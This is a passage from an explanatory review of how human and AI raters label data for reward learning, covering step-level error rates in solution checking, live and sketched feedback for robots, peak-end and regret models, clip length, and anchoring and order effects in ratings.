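A rater who is right on 98% of steps passes an error-free 14-step solution 75% of the time. Two such raters would both pass it 57% of the time. To pass 95% of error-free 14-step solutions, a rater would need to be right on 99.6% of steps.

The same problem affects faulty solutions. To label solution A correctly, a rater must mark eight sound steps as correct and then catch the mistake in step 9. At 98% accuracy per step, a rater does this 83% of the time. Most of the failures come from marking one of the sound steps as wrong.

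False alarms do the most damage when mistakes are rare. If 100 solutions have 14 steps each and ten of them contain a mistake, the rater will flag nearly all ten, but also about 22 of the 90 correct ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged solutions will contain a mistake.

Uesato and colleagues found something similar when their annotators checked solutions with correct answers, where mistakes are much less common. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound, but kappa was only 0.34. For the model with the fewest reported faults, 6.8% of the solutions had a flag from at least one annotator, and none had flags from both. The researchers think mistakes are subtler when the answer is right. That could well be true, but some of the flags were probably false alarms.

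The formula only roughly describes human raters, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. A rater who misunderstands one concept may mislabel several steps of one solution and then label the next solution well. When the same number of errors falls in fewer solutions, more solutions are labelled entirely correctly.

Under the same formula, expert agreement in ProcessBench implies that each expert wrongly flagged about 0.3% of steps in sound grade-school solutions, which averaged 5.1 steps, and about 1% in sound Omni-MATH solutions. Both rates are lower than the 2% in the example, but they exclude the solutions that experts couldn't agree on. At 1% per step, an expert would still wrongly flag at least one step in 13% of sound 14-step solutions.

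Experiments with AI checkers have had similar results. Tyen and colleagues asked language models to judge either a whole solution or each step separately. The models were considerably less accurate on sound solutions when they judged each step, and the researchers suspect that each extra judgment gave the models another chance to raise a false alarm. A sufficiently accurate checker can avoid this problem. When Yeadon and colleagues had models judge physics solutions one step at a time, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrongly flagged only about 3% of the sound ones.

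### Where one step ends and the next begins

The number of judgments a solution needs depends on how it is divided into steps. Language models often separate steps with blank lines, but not consistently. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions consisted of short, incomplete fragments, while others put several pieces of reasoning in one paragraph. They had a language model move the breaks without changing the words, as did Sun and colleagues. Lightman and colleagues instead trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on its own line.

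A badly placed step break can by itself cause a labeling error. In one of Uesato and colleagues' examples, a model correctly added up the sea creatures two children caught, left a blank step, and then gave the right answer. An annotator marked the blank step as a major mistake, though the researchers would have accepted the solution.

Step boundaries may also explain some of the disagreement about where the first mistake is. If one step leaves out a condition and the next relies on its absence, either could reasonably count as the first mistake. In Yeadon and colleagues' test, agreement rose from 43% to 64% when they counted labels one step apart as a match. But a looser rule also allows more matches by chance. When the researchers relaxed the rule in the same way for AI checkers, the success rate of random guesses rose even more than that of the checkers.

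Merging steps into longer ones reduces the number of judgments, but it makes the labels more reliable only if people judge a long step about as well as a short one. If someone merges the steps of solution A into seven pairs and a rater is still right 98% of the time per label, the chance of passing a sound solution rises from 75% to 87%. But if the rater has to check both halves of each pair with the same accuracy as before, the chance stays at 75%, and the labels are less precise about where a mistake is.

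For AI agents, it isn't obvious what a step is. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for annotating records in which an agent may call a tool or delegate work to another agent, and they note that it is unclear which unit people should judge. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reports that three annotators agreed strongly on 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.84. Another annotator had already removed uninformative actions, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area, which may have excluded some of the steps that people would have disagreed about.

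### Is "correct" easier to judge than "useful"?

A step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. For example, rewriting 2x = 6 as 6 = 2x doesn't help to find x. Under the PRM800K instructions, a correct step counts as positive only if it also makes progress towards the solution, and is otherwise neutral. But when Lightman and colleagues used the labels to score whole solutions, the method that worked best counted neutral steps as positive.

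Correctness is probably easier to judge than usefulness, though the evidence is mostly indirect. *PRO-Step* had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 steps that another AI model had already labelled, using the same instructions. Agreement between the two models (kappa) was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for passages of reasoning, where the main question was whether the passage added useful information. However, the labellers were AI models rather than people, and reasoning made up only a tenth of the sample.

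Annotators had similar trouble with broader questions in Yeadon and colleagues' test. When asked how coherent a solution was, they gave the same response 92% of the time, so the label carried almost no information. When asked to classify each mistake, they used two of the categories for three-quarters of their answers. The researchers dropped both questions from the main study.

Whether a step is correct can also be unclear. *ProcessBench* treats a missing justification as a mistake if the solution depends on it, whereas Yeadon and colleagues accept a plausible claim without proof as long as it isn't false. A terse but true step could therefore fail under the first rule and pass under the second. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) reports that agreement varied widely even when people only had to check a step's arithmetic.

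Exploration is especially difficult to label because a good problem-solver may try an approach, see that it fails and abandon it. This caused the most disagreement when Yeadon and colleagues' annotators discussed their labels. The researchers settled on a rule that trying a bad approach isn't a mistake, but making a false claim along the way is. *TrajAudit* (2026), which deals with coding agents, marks a mistake only once the agent has committed to a wrong direction, even if some ideas it explored earlier were incorrect. Fan and colleagues give exploratory steps a neutral label.

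### Right answers with faulty steps

Outcome labels miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, and ProcessBench shows that this is more common on harder problems. Experts found a mistake in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Some of these mistakes are nonsense. One model Uesato and colleagues tested had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

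The 51.8% figure needs some caution because it comes from open models released by 2024, and the rule about missing justifications makes the standard fairly strict. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 154 physics solutions with correct answers, of which 24 (16%) contained a false step. Most of these steps had no effect on the answer. In one solution, the model made a false claim and later corrected it. In another, the same wrong factor appeared in two places and cancelled out.

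The true rate could be higher, because people who know that an answer is right may read the reasoning less critically. Uesato et al., Lightman et al. and Zheng et al. all gave annotators the correct answer or a full solution. Yeadon et al. acknowledge that, for their own labels, having the answer available may have made subtle mistakes easier to miss.

Their experiments with AI checkers suggest that the concern is serious. Giving the models the correct answer raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but showed no sign of helping when the answer was right and the reasoning was faulty. When the researchers told the models that wrong answers were correct, the share of those solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, although the reasoning hadn't changed.

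Having checkers judge a solution before they see the answer, and then letting them revise, may reduce the problem. AI checkers that worked this way found the exact first mistake in 42% of faulty solutions, compared with 38% when they saw the answer from the start and 26% when they never saw it. But revising also led some of them to withdraw correct objections to solutions that had the right answer.

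## How do moment-by-moment scores differ from a verdict on the whole episode?

Unlike a written solution, which stays on the page while someone checks it, a robot or game character keeps moving, and its behaviour seldom comes divided into steps. People can score it as it happens, score each moment of a recording, or watch to the end and give one verdict. A score for a moment often depends on what the person expected the agent to do, and a verdict on an episode need not match the sum of the scores the same person would give its moments. These differences matter more than the amount of detail.

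### Live feedback

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) trains an agent from scores that a person gives while watching it act. The agent learns to predict the person's score for each possible action and takes the action with the highest predicted score. By its third game of Tetris, the agent was clearing more than 50 lines a game, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs that had no human trainer.

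Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, a TAMER agent doesn't add up the rewards it expects in future. The method assumes that the trainer has already thought ahead, for example by considering how a Tetris move leaves the board before praising it. Ignoring future rewards also avoids a known problem. If a trainer praises a robot for every step towards a door and says nothing when it backs away, a robot that maximises total praise can walk back and forth forever.

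Live scores usually arrive 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action they judge, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). The robot in the paper's experiments chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so a button press could refer to any of about 18 actions. TAMER divides the score among the actions in that window. The paper's method, COACH, assumes a fixed delay of six actions and also gives earlier actions credit, which decreases the further back they are.

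The credit given to an earlier action halves in about half a second for ordinary praise, but takes nearly four minutes to halve for a special strong reward. Since the trainer taught each behaviour in under two minutes, pressing the strong-reward button gave substantial credit to everything the robot had done so far. A live score can therefore be almost as coarse as an episode rating.

Live scores also depend on how well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan and colleagues asked crowd workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. The workers scored every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). Depending on the worker's group, the dog in the first two rounds took a bad route, the best route, or an acceptable one that avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. In the last round, every dog took the acceptable route.

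| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the first step of the last round | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people whose dog had been bad and criticism from the rest. MacGlashan and colleagues model such scores with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

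$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's current behavior, $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from situation $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent first takes action $a$ and then behaves as usual. Suppose the bad, acceptable and good routes are worth 2, 6 and 10. Taking the acceptable route then has an advantage of 4 for a dog that usually takes the bad route, 0 for one that usually takes the acceptable route, and −4 for one that usually takes the good route.

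The experiment fits this only in part. An acceptable dog that repeated its usual route should have scored about zero, but it scored −18. The difference between the acceptable and good groups also wasn't significant. People may have compared the dog partly with its own past and partly with the route they wanted it to learn.

Scoring relative to past behaviour is a sensible way to teach, since a trainer can praise a clumsy first attempt, stop praising it once it becomes routine, and later criticise it. But such scores cause problems for an algorithm that treats each one as a measurement of how good an action is. In one demonstration, the trainer taught a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still, the trainer gave it a single reward, and the robot drove off. TAMER had learned to predict a higher score for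 staying, so the single reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive score makes the action more likely.

COACH learned all five behaviours the trainer tried to teach, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques COACH was built to exploit. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the scores represent rewards, advantages or the correct action. The paper proposes a modified version and proves that it converges in all three cases.

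These problems make old live scores hard to reuse. Two people who scored the same action +24 and −18 may agree completely about its quality, but nobody can tell whether they do without knowing how the agent was behaving when each person scored it.

### Drawing a curve over a recording

A person who scores a recording can pause and go back, so reaction time no longer matters. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people draw a curve under a video of a robot arm. The height of the curve, from 0 to 1, shows how close the robot is to completing its task, and a green zone at the top marks the moments when the task is complete. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

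The annotators largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better than others, but they often used the scale differently. One person might draw the curve at 0.2 when the gripper closes on a block and at 0.5 when it lifts it, while another draws 0.5 and 0.8. Training on these scores with squared error would give the reward model conflicting targets.

Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the model mainly on order. Whenever a sketch puts frame $t$ more than 0.2 above frame $q$ from the same episode, the loss is

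$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r(x_q) - r(x_t) + 0.1\}$$

where $r$ is the model's score for a frame. The loss is zero once the model puts the better frame at least 0.1 higher. If it scores the lift at 0.45 and the grasp at 0.40, the loss is 0.05, whichever annotator drew the curve.

This loss never compares frames from different episodes, so a second term, with ten times the weight of the ranking term, puts episodes on a common scale. It requires a score of at least 0.9 for frames that the sketch marks as successful and at most 0.7 for all others. Annotators therefore have to agree only on the point of the scale at which the task is complete.

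Sketching works only if people can reliably say which of two moments is further along in the task. Cabi and colleagues note that this is hard for tasks where speed matters and for repetitive movements such as walking. In a steady walk, a later step doesn't show more progress than an earlier one.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, trained their reward model directly on the height of the curve. Their agent had to find and eat apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors followed a fairly specific rule for drawing the curve, based on the distance to the nearest visible apple, and one contractor drew all the sketches in each round. The sketches were therefore unlikely to differ much in how they used the scale.

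Sketching was much slower here. Each clip lasted 50 frames, less than a second of video, but took far longer than that to sketch. Rahtz and colleagues report about 90 seconds per sketch, though their totals of 8 hours for 500 sketches and 2 hours for another 200 work out to averages of 58 and 36 seconds.

The apple task also shows that a good progress curve can be a bad reward. The curve was highest right next to an apple, so an agent could maximise its total by walking up to an apple and standing there. The researchers therefore had to program a bonus of 100 for eating it. Another solution is to reward changes in the curve instead of its height. If progress goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9 and then stays at 0.9, the sum of the heights keeps growing as the agent waits, but the sum of the changes stays at 0.9.

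Rahtz and colleagues also trained an agent on labels that marked moments as good, unsafe or neutral. It barely managed to eat one of the three apples, while the agent trained on sketches usually ate two. Only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the labels gave little information about the rest, whereas a sketch could show that the agent was getting closer to an apple. Part of the difference probably comes from the programmed bonus, which only the agent trained on sketches had.

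### Marking events instead of choosing numbers

In *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), annotators watch a robot carry out a long task, such as assembling a model aeroplane, and mark where each subtask ends. They also mark intervals in which the robot did something badly, such as misaligning a screw, and intervals in which it lost progress, such as dropping the screw. A program then turns these marks into a progress curve, so the annotators don't have to give any numbers.

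To test the method, 12 annotators labelled 100 recordings, and two reviewers checked each annotation.

| What annotators provided | Accepted without revision | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Subtask boundaries and faulty intervals | 90% | 1.5 |
| Faulty intervals only | 90% | 1.4 |
| Subtask boundaries only | 96% | 1.1 |

Marking events was clearly faster than scoring. The acceptance rates are harder to interpret because they don't measure whether annotators agreed with each other. An annotation passed if reviewers found that it followed the instructions, and each method had its own instructions. Two annotators could follow the same instructions and still disagree about whether a slipping screw was a minor fault or a loss of progress.

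That disagreement would matter a great deal, as one of the study's examples shows. The aeroplane task has nine subtasks, each worth one ninth of the total, and the robot has finished six when it starts to insert a screw. After 8.3 seconds of normal work, it drops the screw. The program puts progress on this subtask at 0.88 just before the drop, then resets it to zero, so overall progress falls from 0.76 to 0.67. For the next 19 seconds, the robot earns nothing as it picks up a drill, carries it to the empty hole and puts it back. It then inserts the screw, and overall progress rises to 0.78. If an annotator had marked the drop as a minor fault, the program would not have reset the subtask and the curve would have kept rising.

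The program uses the same scale for everyone only because the researchers chose that scale. Normal work counts 20 times as much as faulty work of the same length. In a subtask with six seconds of normal work and four of faulty work, the normal part accounts for 97% of the progress. No annotator judged whether 20 was the right ratio, or whether inserting a screw deserves as much credit as attaching a wing.

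The curves seem useful for training. Cao and colleagues retrained an existing robot reward model, RoboMeter, and checked how often it scored well-executed moments above poor ones from the same subtask. When trained on the new curves, it ranked 84% of pairs correctly on the aeroplane task and 87% on the toy car task, compared with 64% and 76% with its original training targets. But each task had only 12 poor moments.

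They also tested whether scores for moments could help when every episode has the same verdict. They collected 12 successful runs on each task and trained the robot to imitate them along with 20 earlier demonstrations. One version counted all actions equally, while the other counted each action fully, half or not at all, depending on how much it raised predicted progress. The robot completed the aeroplane in 9 of 12 trials with weighting and 6 without, and the car in 8 with weighting and 5 without. This fits the idea that successful runs contain wasted movements that a verdict of "success" does not record, but a difference of three trials could easily be luck.

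### Peaks, endings and duration

The simplest way to connect moment-by-moment scores to a verdict on the whole episode is to assume that people add up the scores. Under this rule, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) discuss in their work on how people judge past pleasure and pain, another moment of pain always makes an experience worse. They argue that people's judgments should follow this principle but often don't.

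In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds as the water slowly warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

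Psychologists use two terms for this pattern. Duration neglect means that the length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. The peak-end rule is that they judge it mostly by its most intense moment and its last one. A simple version averages the two.

Suppose someone would score four moments of one robot run 2, 9, 2 and 8, and four moments of another run 7, 7, 7 and 6:

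| | Moments | Sum | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic run | 2, 9, 2, 8 | 21 | 8.5 |
| Steady run | 7, 7, 7, 6 | 27 | 6.5 |

The steady run has the higher sum, but the erratic run scores higher under the peak-end rule. Adding four more 7s to the start of the steady run would raise its sum to 55 but leave its peak-end score at 6.5.

A reward model that adds up moment-by-moment scores can't represent such a judgment directly. If a rater prefers the erratic run, training raises that run's total and lowers the steady run's. It may do this by raising the scores of the two weak moments or by giving steady work little reward. An agent trained on that reward could learn to take risks to produce an impressive moment.

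How far this applies to AI feedback is uncertain. The participants in the cold-water experiment remembered their own pain, while someone rating a robot watches from outside, usually has a goal in mind, and can sometimes replay the episode. A verdict that depends mostly on the ending can also be correct. If the task is to stack two blocks and the top one falls off at the end, it hardly matters how neatly the robot moved.

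The closest match is probably the study of half-hour video conversations described earlier, in which a model divided each participant's overall rating among the turns. Those participants also judged their own feelings from memory. If one funny story and a warm goodbye decided the rating, a model that spreads it across every turn would reward many turns that had no effect on it.

### Summed reward or good decisions

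Short clips leave raters little to forget, but a clip cut from the middle of an episode starts in a situation the agent may not have caused and ends before the consequences appear. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) ask whether people compare such clips by the rewards inside them or by the quality of the agent's decisions.

The standard model adds up the rewards in the clip, a total known as the partial return. Their alternative uses regret, which is how much the agent's actions reduced the best result it could still achieve. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

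$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(\textstyle\sum r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that perfect play would collect from situation $s$ onwards. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of zero. Regret then takes the place of summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better.

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before it crashes. In the other, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Say that a crash costs 100, a scrape costs 5 and safe driving costs nothing:

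| | Best result possible at start | Reward in clip | Best result possible at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The car heading for the wall scores better on summed reward because nothing bad has happened to it yet, but the other car scores better on regret, and most people would surely agree with that ranking.

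Luck also affects the two models differently. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the clip has a high summed reward, but it also has regret because buying the ticket was still a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge clips by either measure, depending on their training and the interface.

One experiment tested which model fits people better by having crowd workers play a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van gained 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. After learning the rules and playing the game, participants compared short clips. Once people who seemed not to understand the game were excluded, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

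The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin flip. It typically gave the option that people chose about a 57% chance, while the summed-reward model gave it 54%. The improvement is small, and neither model explains most of the variation. Still, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

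The summed-reward and regret models both led to near-optimal driving when they had plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often with small samples. Half of the comparison gives summed reward an advantage, because the researchers collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced a van that drove worse than one making random moves.

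However, participants knew the exact value of everything in the game, which must have made good decisions easier to recognise. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not know which actions are mistakes. The visible outcome would then matter more, and the regret model would probably fit less well.

Earlier evidence from video games supports the same conclusion. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on comparisons of short clips. In the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, even though the game gave points only for passing it. The agent trained on their choices did better than a comparable agent trained on the game's real score, because it could learn from clips in which it hadn't yet passed anyone. However, there was only one run with human labels.

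Comparing two complete episodes by return or by regret gives the same result when both start from the same situation and each action has a predictable outcome. Both episodes then have the same starting value and nothing left to gain at the end, so they differ only in their rewards. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there.

Summed reward has another weakness in tasks that can end early. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so people's choices between such clips can't show whether each step should have a reward of −1 or +1. But an agent that gets −1 per step will hurry to its goal, while one that gets +1 will avoid reaching it. Regret depends on which actions are best, so under a regret model the two rewards predict different choices.

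*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge behavior by regret but developers assume people are adding up rewards. The learned model then approximates each action's advantage, which is how its long-term result compares with that of optimal play. This resembles the assumption in TAMER that live praise already accounts for an action's long-term consequences.

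### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and people typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. With longer clips, the time they needed grew roughly linearly with clip length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clip at which this linear growth began, because a shorter one would lose context without saving much time.

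They also tried single frames on the simulated robots and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. But in that test the computer supplied the answers using the true reward, so the result shows that a single frame contains less information, not that people judge frames less reliably.

In the game Q*bert, an agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, while one trained on simulated comparisons eventually played nearly as well as an agent with access to the real score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game may be confusing and hard for people to judge.

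The right clip length depends on how long it takes for a meaningful event to happen. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate clips of simulated robots. Clips of 50 steps were enough for Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the researchers found 50 steps too short to judge and allowed up to 200. They avoided much longer clips because these tend to be harder for reward learning methods to use.

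Participants could choose how many rating levels to use, and they used between 4 and 12. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people care about things the programmed reward leaves out. That is plausible, since the instructions told participants to favour slow, controlled movements and to rate a Hopper clip with several hops above one with a single hop, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern.

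Their method, R4, handles these differences by using only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted total reward, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The earlier rating-based method from White and colleagues instead pushes clips with the same rating towards the middle of a fixed band, as if they were equally good.

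With the same human ratings, R4 trained better robots, with average final scores of −28 against −45 on Reacher and 1,410 against 724 on Hopper (higher is better). It did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. As in White and colleagues' experiment, each person trained a separate reward model, so differences in how people used the rating scale didn't matter. R4 still ranks clips by the sum of their predicted rewards, so a rater who judged mainly by the best hop or the final fall would mislead it, as they would the older methods.

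## What do anchoring, drift and fatigue do to labels?

Real raters change while they work, although the rater model introduced earlier gives each person a fixed offset (how generous they are) and a fixed sensitivity (how strongly their labels respond to quality). Anchoring happens when something the rater has just seen pulls the next label up or down. Drift is a slow change in the offset over hours or weeks. Fatigue makes people less sensitive to quality, or leads them to answer without judging at all. Showing two items side by side protects labels well against drift but does little about fatigue.

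### The pull of the previous item

The most precise measurements of anchoring come from tone-identification experiments like those George Miller reviewed. If the tones are numbered from 1, the quietest, to 10, people give tone 5 a slightly higher number just after tone 9 than just after tone 1. Psychologists call this assimilation, because the answer moves towards the previous item. Tones from further back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) write in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* that they know of no experiment of this type without strong effects of earlier items, unless people identified everything perfectly.

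Assimilation grows as the task gets harder. In one experiment, people identified lines by length, and their answers shifted more towards the length of the previous line when the lines were dim and shown briefly. In another, people guessed with nothing to look at, and their guesses moved towards the answer the experimenter had just announced as correct.

### Are ratings comparisons in disguise?

The psychologist Donald Laming proposed an explanation in 1984. He argued that, with few exceptions, people judge the strength of a sensation relative to its immediate context, so the number they give a tone reflects a comparison with the previous tone. *Relativity in Human Judgment* (Laming, 2025) bases this argument on an experiment in which people gave numbers to the loudness of 27 tones. When two successive tones were equally loud, the second number usually stayed close to the first, but the two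 numbers were much less closely related when the tones differed a lot. We would expect this if people start from the last tone and its number, and become less precise as the difference in loudness grows. In his own experiment, Laming collected 36,000 judgments from four listeners and found the same pattern when they identified tones without being told the right answers.

Stewart and colleagues turned the idea into a model. If the experimenter has just said that the last tone was a 6, and the new one sounds about two steps louder, the listener answers 8 without needing a lasting memory of what an 8 sounds like. Errors come mainly from converting the perceived difference into a number of steps. This would explain the limit that Miller found on how many levels people can identify.

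An experiment by Stewart and Chater supports the model. Listeners identified eight levels of loudness, and each sound was randomly either a pure tone or a hiss. When a hiss followed a tone, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, but listeners were also less accurate, presumably because a hiss is hard to compare with a tone. If people judged each sound absolutely and the previous one merely biased them, less influence should have made them more accurate.

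Other evidence suggests that people do remember absolute levels, if poorly. When experimenters changed the loudness of the whole set from one day to the next, people's answers leaned towards the previous day's scale. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, asked people how far each line differed in length from the one before. They did this badly, and their pattern of errors was quite different from when they identified lines. When people matched a line to one of eight displayed lines, their errors were much more like those in identification, so Guest and colleagues think people compare each item with examples stored in memory. Other critics objected that the relative model fails to predict higher accuracy after a large jump between items. Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this when fitted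 to the answers trial by trial, though it underestimates the effect.

In both theories, raters compare each item with something they remember, but the theories differ on what people collecting ratings should fix. They need to pay attention to the order of items if the last item matters most, or to the examples used to train raters if stored examples matter most.

It is uncertain how far results with tones apply to essays. Laming's own everyday example is a teacher marking a bundle of exam scripts. Because the true marks are unknown, nobody can test whether one mark influences the next as an experimenter can with tones.

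### Effects of order in real annotation

With enough raters, their average can stand in for the true score. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, used this approach on existing datasets. They predicted each label from an expert label or average score and from the same worker's previous label:

$$y_{t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, y_{t-1} + \beta_2\, g_t + e_t$$

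Here $y_t$ is the worker's label for the current item, $y_{t-1}$ is their label for the previous item, and $g_t$ is the reference label. If workers judged each item on its own, $\beta_1$ would be zero. A positive value means assimilation and a negative one means contrast.

One dataset contained translations that workers had scored with a 100-point slider, in batches of 100. Each batch included hidden repeats and deliberately damaged translations, which the researchers used to sort careful workers from careless ones. This table shows $\beta_1$ in each third of a batch:

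| Workers | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Rejected for poor quality | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

The careful workers relied a little on their previous score at first, probably because they were still learning to use the scale, and less as they went on. The rejected workers relied on it far more throughout.

Mathur and colleagues found that when a good worker's previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next one rose by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. But when they compared translations that followed a low-scoring one with those that followed a high-scoring one, the gap was 0.18 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12, because everyone who judged a batch saw it in the same order.

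The two results are hard to reconcile exactly, since the coefficient implies a gap of only about 0.07. The coefficient probably understates the effect, because the reference scores came from workers who had seen the same order, so those scores already contained some of the bias. The larger gap may overstate the effect, because some good translations will have followed other good ones by chance.

Yes-or-no labels showed the opposite pattern. Workers read two sentences and said whether one event happened before the other. Among those who were at least 60% accurate, $\beta_1$ was −0.57 on the log-odds scale. A worker with a 50% chance of answering "true" after a "false" would have a 36% chance after a "true". The effect was smaller when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of identical answers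 to end. Step labels may also be at risk, because someone who has marked eight steps in a row as correct may start to feel that a mistake is due.

Assimilation and contrast can therefore both occur, and the format seems to affect which one does. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were on a numerical scale. One annotator noticed a contrast effect in which texts that followed several highly subjective ones got lower scores than they otherwise would have. The people who trained a virtual dog in the earlier experiment similarly praised a mediocre route after a bad one and criticised it after a good one.

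Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a separate random order, so that the effects of earlier items differ between workers and mostly cancel out when scores are averaged. This may lower measured agreement, because a shared order biases everyone's scores in the same direction and makes workers look more consistent. Random ordering also doesn't remove the bias from an item that only one person labels. A translation system's average score can still be accurate in that case, because its translations follow good and bad ones about equally often. But a reward model learns from individual items, so each biased score becomes a slightly wrong training target.

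### Order within a pair

A comparison gives the rater a visible reference point, which should leave less room for the previous item. But the rater may also favour whichever option comes first. A small change to the Bradley-Terry formula describes this:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2+\beta)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the first and second answers, and $\beta$ is the advantage of coming first. If $\beta$ is 0.2, people choose the first of two equal answers 55% of the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 77% of the time when it comes first and 69% when it comes second. The average is 73%, the same as without bias. Randomising the order therefore removes almost all the bias from pooled data, although each vote still contains some extra noise.

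Position effects vary between studies. All fifteen of the painting experts described earlier chose the first-listed painting more than half the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found no such preference among 300 crowd workers who compared chatbot answers in random positions (p = 0.59). With nearly 3,000 choices, even a 53–47 split would very probably have shown up. The result applies to the group, so some workers could still have favoured the first answer and others the second.

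### Scales with examples on them

If people compare each item with something anyway, a designer can choose what they compare it with. *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) replaced the words on a rating scale with examples. To rate how toxic an online comment is, a worker moves a slider along a line where seven other comments are already placed.

Their first experiment compared this scale with an ordinary seven-point one. Workers rated the toxicity of comments, how filling a meal in a photo would be, and the age of a person in a portrait. Ten people rated each item on each scale. Chen and colleagues report disagreement as a standard error. Converted to a standard deviation on a 100-point scale, the results were roughly as follows:

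| Task | Ordinary scale | Scale with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 23 | 20 |
| How filling a meal is | 20 | 18 |
| Age | 9 | 14 |

Examples reduced disagreement by about 13% on the first two tasks but increased it by about 60% on the third, which involved age. All three changes were statistically significant. Examples probably increased disagreement about age because everyone already understands age in years, while workers who saw only example photos first had to estimate the ages of the people in them. Toxicity has no shared unit, so an example is more informative than the words "somewhat toxic". Chen and colleagues concluded that examples should supplement written labels, and their full system uses both.

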